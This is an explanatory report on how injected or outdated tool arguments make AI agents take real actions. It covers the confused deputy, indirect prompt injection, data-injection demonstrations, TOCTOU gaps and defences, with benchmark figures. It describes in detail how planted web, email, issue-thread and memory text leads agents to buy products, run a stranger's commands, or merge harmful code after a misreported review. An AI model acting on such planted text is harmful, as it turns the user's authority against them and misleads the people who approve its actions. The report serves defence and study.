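# Outdated or Injected Tool Arguments in AI Agents: How They Trigger Real Actions and How the Damage Is Limited

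## What is a tool argument, and when does a wrong one do harm?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is ordinary software that might fetch a web page, write a file, run a command or send an email. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value, called an argument, for each of its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a weather tool that takes a location as its argument. When asked about the weather in Paris, the model writes a call with Paris as the location.

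A wrong location given to a weather tool produces a useless forecast and little other harm. When a tool acts on the world, a wrong argument can send a private document to a stranger or destroy a file, and the user may find out only afterwards. An attacker may have supplied the wrong value, the model may have chosen badly, or the value may have been correct an hour earlier.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise this web page and email the summary to my manager". The agent has tools to fetch web pages, look people up in the company directory, and send email with `send_email(recipient, body)`.

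1. The application that hosts the model sends it the user's request, together with a description of each tool and its arguments. This text is the start of the model's context, the material from which the model produces its next output.
2. The model answers with a tool call, here a request to fetch the page.
3. The application extracts the arguments from the call and runs the tool.
4. The application adds the result, in this case the text of the page, to the context and runs the model again.
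5. The model writes its next call. It looks up the manager, and then calls `send_email` with an address and a summary. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a call.

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* describes the same design, in which the model outputs the name of a function and "suggested arguments". *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regular, deterministic program makes the call. That program takes the address from the model's output and passes it to the mail service.

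A tool call is a suggestion only if a person or program can stop it before it runs, and often neither can. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it; developers who want a person to approve actions first have to write the loop themselves. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, and those calls have usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of them.

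The email tool is logged in to the mail service as the user. The user may write to anyone, so the service has no basis for rejecting a recipient. The message goes to whatever address the call contains, under the user's name.

Software can check the form of a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments conform to the tool's declared schema, so that a text field holds text and no required field is missing. Arguments can conform to the schema and still be wrong, for example when a correctly spelled address belongs to the wrong person.

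### Recipient and body

The agent needs the web page's text to write the body of the email, since the task is to summarize that page. But the page should not affect who receives the email, because the user already specified "my manager".

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use almost the same example in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* and conclude that the security boundary lies inside the tool call, between one argument and another. An authority-bearing argument, such as a recipient, web address, file path, shell command or database query, determines whom or what an action reaches, or what the software executes. A content argument, such as a summary or message body, is the material that the tool sends or writes. In a tool that saves files, the path is an authority-bearing argument and the text of the file is a content argument.

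A safeguard that ignores this difference has to judge the call as a whole. It can block every call that untrusted text has influenced, in which case the manager never gets the summary, or it can let such calls through and risk the author of the web page choosing the recipient.

Content arguments can do damage too. A manager may trust a false claim or fraudulent link in a summary because a colleague sent it, and Fan and colleagues exclude that kind of attack from their method's scope. Harm is possible even when every argument matches the request. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from an old project into a new one, and then to publish the new project. The file contained a private key. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, carry out both steps and expose the key.

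The risk also depends on how precise the user's request is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by what the user leaves open. A user can state both the action and its arguments, name the action but leave the details to be read from a document ("pay this bill"), or name no action and tell the agent to do whatever a message asks. Attacks succeeded far more often against requests that left the action open, and Ma and colleagues note that people typically delegate details instead of spelling them out. The request in the example names the action but says "my manager" instead of giving an address, so the agent has to find the address and could get it wrong.

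Developers can sometimes close that opening. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, an application that only mails summaries to one manager could keep the address in its own code and have the model write only the body. A general assistant has to be able to write to anyone, so it needs the recipient argument.

### Three ways to get the recipient wrong

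Suppose `send_email` runs with the wrong address. An outsider may have planted the address in the web page. The page is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, and its author can add text meant to steer any agent that reads it. Planting text so that the agent acts against the user's wishes is called indirect prompt injection. The planted text may be worded as an instruction or simply as a fact, such as a manager's contact details.

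The address may instead be out of date. The agent looked up the user's manager in the morning, the user moved to another team at noon, and the agent sent the email to the old manager in the afternoon. A value that was correct when the agent read it but wrong by the time the tool ran is called a stale argument. In this example, the directory was a reliable source and there was no attack.

A wrong argument can also come from the model's own mistake. It may pick the wrong person when two people in the directory share a surname, or guess an address from the pattern of the others. Adam and colleagues list both confusion and prompt injection as reasons models pass incorrect arguments, and the damage they list, deleted emails and overwritten configuration files, is the same for both.

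The tool cannot distinguish these cases because it receives the same input in all of them. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says a tool call contains an identifier that matches the call to its result, the tool's name, and an object holding the arguments. None of these fields records where a value came from. The mail software receives a valid address and some text, under a login that is allowed to send the message.

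The agent's closing report is no more reliable, because the agent will probably write that the summary has gone to the manager. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that even a correct final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, and that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A record of which sources a value came from, called its provenance, would expose the address taken from the web page but not the stale one, which came from the right source.

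Whether a wrong recipient does harm depends on the rest of the call and on whether its effects can be undone. A message to a non-existent address bounces. A summary of a public web page is worth little to a stranger who receives it. Sending a stranger text drawn from the user's private mail is serious, because nobody can reliably recall an email.

### From the confused deputy to excessive agency

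This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

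The file name was an authority-bearing argument, and the compiler used its own authority on a value that the user had chosen. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the system that housed it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The code was correct until the compiler gained its extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that users could pass on only the access they already had.

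*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security company Semgrep, applies the idea to AI agents. The idea fits closely because an agent that takes a recipient from a web page lets the page's author act with the user's authority. The agent is in one respect worse off than the compiler, which received the user's file name as a separate input. A model receives the user's request and the page's text in one context and has to infer from the wording which parts to follow.

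Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of that weakness and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They showed that an attacker could stay out of the conversation and plant text where a model was likely to retrieve it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their test application could search the web, read and send email, and read an address book, but it used prepared content and had no connection to real systems. In one demonstration, planted text in an email caused the agent to send that text on to the user's contacts. They also steered Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot. They argued that when a model retrieves documents, processing untrusted text is comparable to running untrusted code. The demonstrations established that the attack works but were not designed to measure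 how often it succeeds.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, covers this damage in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". This definition covers both the planted address and the mistaken one. The stale address fits less well, since the model may not have malfunctioned at all. OWASP attributes the root cause to the system around the model, which has too many functions, too broad permissions or too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox but uses a plugin that can also send messages.

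*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. Prompt injection stayed first, although OWASP concedes that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but it means the ranking depends partly on expert judgement. The new edition also drew on thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026), and these seem to match expert judgement better for excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, said the two agree more clearly on this risk than on any other.

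### Attack success rate and utility

Tests of agents and their safeguards use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the harmful action. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a safeguard in place.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 user tasks in total and a set of attacker goals for each setting. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in its setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four settings together give 629. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. A language model doesn't do the judging because the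 planted text might mislead it too. *AgentDojo* measures utility both with and without attacks. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent solved it with no adversarial side effects.

An attack success rate means little by itself, since an agent that never acts has a rate of zero. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the logs showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before the test could measure resistance. Incompetence can also lower the rate. Among the models of 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable ones easier to attack, and they suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

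Safeguards can also raise security scores by reducing the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found that most either reduced utility considerably or left the agent insecure. Fan and colleagues tried a safeguard on the model Qwen-plus that isolates whole calls from untrusted content. The share of attacks that failed rose from 88.9% to 100%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 60.8% to 29.9%. With 27 attack tasks and 97 ordinary ones, that works out to three more attacks stopped and 30 more ordinary tasks left undone.

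A high utility score is misleading without the attack success rate, because an agent that blocks no attacks can still score well. Fan and colleagues also ran 17 small scenarios that mixed legitimate actions with attacks. With no safeguard, every legitimate action and every attack went through.

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tests define "success" differently. AgentDojo counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, while a second test in *Render Before Reading* counts any call to the tool the attacker wanted. Both measures mostly miss stale arguments. An outdated address involves no attacker, so using it doesn't change the attack success rate. And in a simulated office where only the agent changes anything, the manager's directory entry never goes out of date.

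## How does text written by an outsider end up in a tool argument?

The agent loop adds every tool result to the model's context, so the context can contain an outsider's words as well as the user's request when the model writes its next call. An attacker only needs to put text where an agent will later read it. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers controlled a fixed part of a single email, code file or web page, and had no other access to the agent.

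### Routes into the context

Web pages are the most open route. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) lists site owners, contributors and adversaries among those who can embed instructions in a page. Researchers at Google searched for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages each month. They looked for phrases typical of planted instructions, used Gemini to sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the planted text was a prank, a request for a certain kind of summary, an attempt to promote a business, or a way to keep AI agents off the site. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, and these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search missed most social media, which the archive leaves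 out, and any planted instructions that didn't use known phrases.

Email, calendar invitations and shared documents let an outsider target a specific person. In January 2026, Miggo Security used calendar invitations to steer Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that text planted in Google's office applications may take effect without any direct input from the user.

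Coding agents read the projects they work on, which often include other people's code. Many projects also contain a file called AGENTS.md, which holds guidance for coding agents. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents will read anything in that file. The research institute AI Now found that when users asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to assess the security of third-party code, an attacker could get the agents to run malicious code on the user's system.

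On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, outsiders can also open an issue (a public thread about a bug or request), comment on one, or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). According to Digital Today, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google) and Copilot Agent (GitHub) could wrongly treat text in all of these places as instructions.

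A tool's supplier provides the description that tells the model when to use it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists malicious tool descriptions and tool responses as a separate route, alongside images, audio and messages from other agents. The supplier can also change a description after the user has accepted the tool. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. Over six weeks, suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions on connectors already in use, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). These figures are not evidence that the suppliers meant harm.

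Some agents also save notes between sessions, and these can include outside text. The Next Web describes an experiment in which researchers sent an agent's user a single email. In more than half of the trials, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint found that a web page or document could plant a fake supplier or support contact in an agent's memory, and the agent might present it as fact months later. By then the text comes from the agent's own memory, and the page that supplied it may be gone.

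### From the context to the argument

After the text enters the context, it still has to affect a tool call. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) call a tool a source if its result may contain an attacker's text, and a sink if using it may have a security-relevant effect, such as sending an email. They describe three ways text can get from a source to a sink.

- The model copies, summarises, translates or rewords the text into an argument. In the example of the emailed summary, the model might copy an address from the web page into the recipient field.
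- The text influences which tool the model calls, or whether it calls one at all, without appearing in the call. The page might lead the agent to send a second email that the user never requested.
- The agent stores the text and uses it in a later session. An address saved today might become the recipient of a message next month.

A filter that compares an argument's wording with the web page's catches only the simplest of these cases. In one test by Cai and colleagues, an agent reworded planted material so thoroughly that its report contained no exact phrase from the page.

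### Why the model has no enforced boundary

Database software once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A website would build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would execute. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

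Language models have no equivalent, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could repair Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, but David C argues that developers can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

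Developers label each passage in the context with special markers that show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Training teaches the model to obey the user and to treat tool results as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a label from the model's internal activity. They used the same training text under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label.

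Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. With the correct labels, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed its label. The same confusion predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

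Training can still teach a model to refuse most planted instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that models do this largely by recognising familiar attacks, and that they don't reliably identify where the text came from. They cite tests in which human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a model that resists known attacks may fail against one with unfamiliar wording.

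### Instruction injection and data injection

Even a model that never mistook a web page for an instruction would be open to another attack. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the context into three parts:

- *I*, the instructions, consists mainly of the developer's instructions and the user's request.
- *T*, the trusted data, is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender's name on an email or the record of which tools have run.
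- *U*, the untrusted data, is whatever an outsider can influence, such as the subject and body of an email.

A tool result usually contains both data from the service and data from outsiders. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender field, but a stranger may have written everything else.

The attacker's text, *A*, always starts in the untrusted data, because the attacker can't write anywhere else. The two attacks differ in which part of the context the model mistakes it for. In slightly simplified notation:

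| Attack | What the model receives | What its output resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) | model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*) |
| Data injection | model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) | model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*) |

The plus sign means that the attacker's text is inside that part of the context. In instruction injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker had added a line to the user's request. In data injection, it responds as if the tool had supplied the attacker's information.

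In the second row *I* stays the same, so the agent still pursues the user's task. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a file to whoever requested it in the latest email from the finance department. If the model mistakes part of a stranger's message for an email from finance, the agent follows the user's request but sends the file to the wrong recipient. The user can't prevent this with more careful instructions. "Only act on requests from finance" would make the agent rely on the sender's name, which the attacker has forged.

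This definition doesn't cover every false statement that a model accepts as true. If a web page gives the wrong phone number and the agent repeats it, the model has still treated the page as ordinary web content. Choi and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss a separate study of job applicants who hid invented experience in their CVs. The screening models accepted the claims as true but didn't mistake them for trusted data.

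The attack works because a model follows the layout of a tool result only approximately. The layout separates records and fields, and an ordinary program follows it exactly, so an outsider's comment stays inside the comment field whatever it contains. A model may mistake text in the comment that resembles the layout for a separate record, even though the tool has worked correctly. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data, which is easier to find out for software that runs on the user's machine than for a service on a remote server.

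Searches for planted text are likely to miss this attack. In its survey, Google looked for wording typical of instructions, so the results give little idea of how much planted data is already on the web.

### Three demonstrations

Choi and colleagues tested the attack on real agents, using test material they had prepared. In one demonstration, a user asked a web agent to summarise the product reviews on a shopping page, and one of the reviews was planted. The agent tried to click a button to show more of a review, but clicked the button to buy the product instead. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. The wrong value was the button's identifier, which is an authority-bearing argument.

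The other two demonstrations used the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asked the agent to fix an error by applying the solution the project's maintainer had recommended in an issue thread. The agent mistook a stranger's command for the maintainer's and ran it on the developer's computer. When nobody had tampered with the thread, the agents generally refused to run commands from unknown commenters.

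In the last demonstration, the developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code looked good. Part of the contributor's description contained a harmless version of the code, and the agent mistook that part for a record of its own earlier work. It treated the review as done and merged the harmful code without looking at the real change. The coding agents asked for approval before they acted, but they based those requests on their own mistaken account of events.

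ChatGPT and Claude made a similar mistake when they named the wrong person as the sender of an email, as did Claude Code when it attributed an ordinary member's Slack message to the channel's administrator. These errors affected only the agents' answers, but an agent that misidentifies a sender may also reply to the wrong person.

### How often data injection succeeded

Choi and colleagues first tested six models outside an agent: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model a tool result and a simple question, such as who had written the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the planted value.

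Depending on the model, 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks succeeded on JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange structured data. On web-page data, the success rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for both OpenAI models. The web-page data was synthetic and made up only 45 of the 157 test cases, so small differences between models mean little.

Newer models have since replaced all six, but the weakness did not disappear with the first replacements. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, that the shopping-page attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8.

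The researchers then tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2, using an adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark with 96 ordinary tasks, 108 new data-injection attacks and the benchmark's 935 existing instruction-injection attacks. With no defence beyond the model's own training, 0.2% of the instruction-injection attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data-injection attacks. Across all the defences they added, at most 0.7% of the instruction-injection attacks succeeded, compared with up to 50% of the data-injection attacks.

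Part of that gap may exist because the instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark, so the model's developers had more chance to train against them than against the data attacks, which were new. The comparison shows that defences against known instruction attacks don't carry over to data injection, but not that a determined attacker would find instruction injection almost impossible.

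### Nine defences and what they cost

Choi and colleagues analysed nine types of defence and ran eight of them on the GPT-5.2 agent, including the hardening already built into the model. This report uses the term "action policies" for what they call agent sandboxing, because it restricts which calls an agent may make and with which arguments. Without any added defence, the agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks.

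| Defence | What it does | Data-injection success | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hardening | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 49.1% | Doesn't separate trusted from untrusted data |
| Input guardrail | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% | Has no training on planted data |
| Output guardrail | Uses a second model to check that actions fit the request | 45.4% | The harmful actions do fit the request |
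| Plan-then-execute | Fixes the steps before the agent reads outside text | 40.7% | Planted values can still fill in the steps |
| Dual-LLM | Has a model without tools read outside text and pass on values | 25.0% | The values it passes on may be wrong |
| Action policies | Allow or block calls according to written rules | 22.2% | Needs detailed rules; 81.4% of ordinary tasks completed |
| Data-flow tracking | Labels values by source and restricts their use | 23.1%, or 0% in strict mode | Needs detailed rules; 36.5% of ordinary tasks completed in strict mode |
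| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable codes to field names and identifiers | 28.7% | Works only on structured data; 83.3% of ordinary tasks completed |
| Sanitisation | Strips characters that could imitate the layout | Tested on models only | Damages legitimate content |

Guardrails fail because they look for signs that someone is giving the agent new orders. The input guardrail, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. The output guardrail sent 14 data attacks to a human reviewer. It identified the planted data as the cause in only one case and gave an unrelated reason in the other 13, which could easily lead to the wrong decision.

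Plan-then-execute and dual-LLM designs prevent outside text from influencing what the agent decides to do. This stops instruction injection, but a plan such as "find the maintainer's fix and apply it" still requires the agent to fill in the fix from the issue thread. Developers could set every argument when they write the plan, but then the agent couldn't adapt to what it finds.

Action policies stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without them, because some rules covered the argument that the attacker had changed. Writing such rules for every tool takes a lot of work, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy. Only data-flow tracking stopped every attack, and it did so only in strict mode, which left the agent unable to finish most ordinary tasks.

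The button attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, because Atlas generated random identifiers for page elements while it was running. An attacker writing a review in advance could not know which identifier the "buy" button would get. The three vulnerable agents numbered the elements of a page in order, so an attacker could predict the button's number and refer to it in a review.

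The protection depends on the identifiers staying secret. In the tests on web-page data, the attack success rate fell to zero when the attacker guessed them wrongly or didn't guess, but a correct guess brought it back to between 60% and 100%. Randomisation also can't protect free-form text, which has no field names to randomise. It didn't stop attacks that added a false entry to a list the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a bank history when the user had asked for the total. On JSON, it lowered some models' accuracy even when there was no attack. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1%, while GPT-5.2's fell by less than one percentage point.

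Sanitisation works well against SQL injection because a database recognises only certain exact characters as part of a command. A model may also recognise rough imitations of such characters, so the filter has to remove many more, including some that web addresses and file paths need. In the tests on models alone, sanitisation cut the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from above 81% to around 70% on JSON, and from nearly perfect to between 67.2% and 80.6% on web pages.

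The paper's summary table is more favourable than these results. It marks action policies, data-flow tracking, randomisation and sanitisation as able to prevent data injection, subject to the limits listed above. But action policies and randomisation each let through more than a fifth of the attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent. The table shows what a defence could do with good rules and suitable data, which developers may not have.

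### How the vendors responded

Choi and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, which doesn't commit them to a fix. Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. Gavish, writing for Google about indirect prompt injection in general, says it is not a problem that developers solve once.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers who reported vulnerabilities in their agents but issued no public advisories, according to The Next Web. Without an advisory, users running an older version may never learn that it is vulnerable.

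## How does an argument become out of date before it is used?

Arguments can go stale without any attacker, and there are four common causes:

- The world changes between the moment the agent reads something and the moment it acts.
- The agent takes no account of how much time has passed since it last looked.
- The agent reuses a saved result or memory that no longer holds.
- An instruction or restriction drops out of the agent's context during a long task.

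An attacker who controls a web page can also exploit these gaps by changing the page while the agent is deciding what to do. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch the change, because the page contains none.

### A lost edit

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a paragraph to a project plan, which a colleague also edits.

| Time | Event | Version of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the plan | 7 |
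| 10:02 | The colleague corrects the delivery date and saves | 8 |
| 10:03 | The agent writes back its copy with the new paragraph | 9 |

Version 9 has the new paragraph but the old delivery date, because the file text passed as an argument was out of date. The path was correct. The write succeeded, so nobody got an error message, and the colleague may not notice for weeks that the correction is gone.

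The three minutes between reading and writing are a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, when something can change after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. This is an old problem in operating systems, where a program might check a file by name and then open whatever file has that name a moment later. Agents make the gap longer because the model has to process each result and write its next call before the agent can act.

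### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in the 97 user tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, and named the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench, after "time-of-check to time-of-use". They checked each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand and labelled 56 tasks vulnerable, meaning that an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it had not changed.

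The labels mark places where a change could cause an error. They don't show how often errors would occur, which depends on how often other people edit the same calendar within those few seconds.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures on an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
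| State integrity monitoring | Software watches the sequence of calls for risky pairs, stops the agent and alerts the user | Flagged 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own vulnerable plans |
| Tool fusing | Software joins a risky pair of calls into one tool | In the Slack setting, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting could not help much because most of the requests already specified which tools to use. It did not make any safe plan vulnerable.

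The monitor relied on GPT-4o to decide in advance which pairs of tools were risky, using only the tools' descriptions. This ignored the user's request, even though the same pair can be harmless in one task and risky in another. The monitor caught at most 25% of vulnerable sequences, which the paper's abstract calls "up to 25% detection accuracy". On the agent's own plans, it separated vulnerable from safe ones only slightly better than chance.

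Fusing the two calls had the clearest effect. It saves time by removing the model's turn between them, so it suits only pairs in which the second call doesn't depend on the model's reading of the first result. It also doesn't lock anything, so a colleague's edit could still happen in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

With all three countermeasures, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the hand labelling, which found 55 of 66 plans vulnerable. It may count only cases the monitor flagged, since a 14% detection rate would catch about eight of the 55 vulnerable plans, or 12% of all 66. If so, the true share after the countermeasures was much higher than 8%.

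### Write only if the version is unchanged

A version check prevents the lost edit. At 10:03 the agent's application sends the storage service a request to save the file only if it is still at version 7. The file is at version 8, so the service rejects the request. The agent reads version 8, adds its paragraph, and sends a new request to save only if the file is still at version 8. The saved file then has both the paragraph and the corrected date.

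The service has to compare the versions and save the file as one indivisible step. If the application first read the version number and then sent an ordinary write, the colleague could save between those two steps. Many systems support conditional writes, including HTTP, the web's protocol, through its If-Match header.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work for agents. The study ran 16 computer administration operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role, on a PostgreSQL database. In scripted trials, a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Without a check, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe write. A separate check before the write gave the same figure, because the data always changed between the check and the write. With the version check built into the write, none of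 3,520 trials ended in an unsafe write.

The separate check did far better when changes arrived at random times, with unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. It may therefore be adequate against accidental changes, but not against an attacker who can choose when the change happens.

A version check can also fail if the model has to copy the version number into its tool call, because it may copy the number wrongly and the wrong number may happen to match the new version. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models, and 4.9% led to unsafe writes when the check used the model's number. Most of these came from Phi-4-mini, which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. When the application recorded the number itself at the time of reading, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes. Larger models probably copy more accurately, but the application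 can record the number without a model.

### Harmless changes and missing conditions

A version check detects that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data set that has passed validation. If an auditor adds a note or the data set later fails validation, the version number rises and the check blocks the agent. In the scripted trials, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that would have been safe despite a change elsewhere in the system.

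The alternative to a version check is to write down the conditions that make the action safe, such as "validation passed and not yet published", and have the database test them as it writes. This blocked none of the harmless cases and allowed no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had declared. The agent completed its task safely in 74.4% of trials, compared with 38.1% with the version check.

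A condition check catches only the problems that someone thought to list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three. It missed the other two because the change was in another table, so the version of the record being written stayed the same. In one of these, a new job had started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete.

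A refused write can also lead to further mistakes, since the agent has to decide what to do next. The researchers tested this with four small models in cases where every retry was unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. This clearer message kept most models from retrying, though the database would have blocked these retries anyway.

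### Why email has no equally simple check

A version check works on a file because the storage service holds both the data that may have changed and the file the agent wants to write. An email depends on facts held elsewhere, such as the company directory's record of the user's manager, so the mail service has no version number to compare.

The application can look up the manager again just before sending the email, which shortens the gap between lookup and sending from hours to a fraction of a second. Some gap remains because the two steps happen in different systems. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which one system confirmed the agent's permission and another made the change. When someone withdrew the permission between the two steps, the change still went through. They suggest having the system that makes the change verify the decision itself, but ordinary mail services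 can't verify who someone's manager is.

A file service may keep old versions, which lets the colleague recover from a bad write. A delivered email stays in the recipient's inbox.

### Clicks on a live page

Web pages often change while an agent is using them. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the article link. A person sees the advertisement and waits or closes it, but an agent that took a screenshot before it appeared may click on the advertisement instead of the article.

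An argument can become out of date because the page can change while the model is reasoning. A single reasoning step typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, and the page's scripts and timers keep running during that time. Browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to pause a page, and pausing it would interfere with how modern sites work.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents, including Browser-Use, WebVoyager, Agent-S and sample agents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They built nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real sites, among them eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. The changes were of three kinds:

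- *Layout changes.* A pop-up or a rotating advertisement takes the place of the intended button.
- *Data changes.* A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to buy at up to $600.
- *Expiry.* A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

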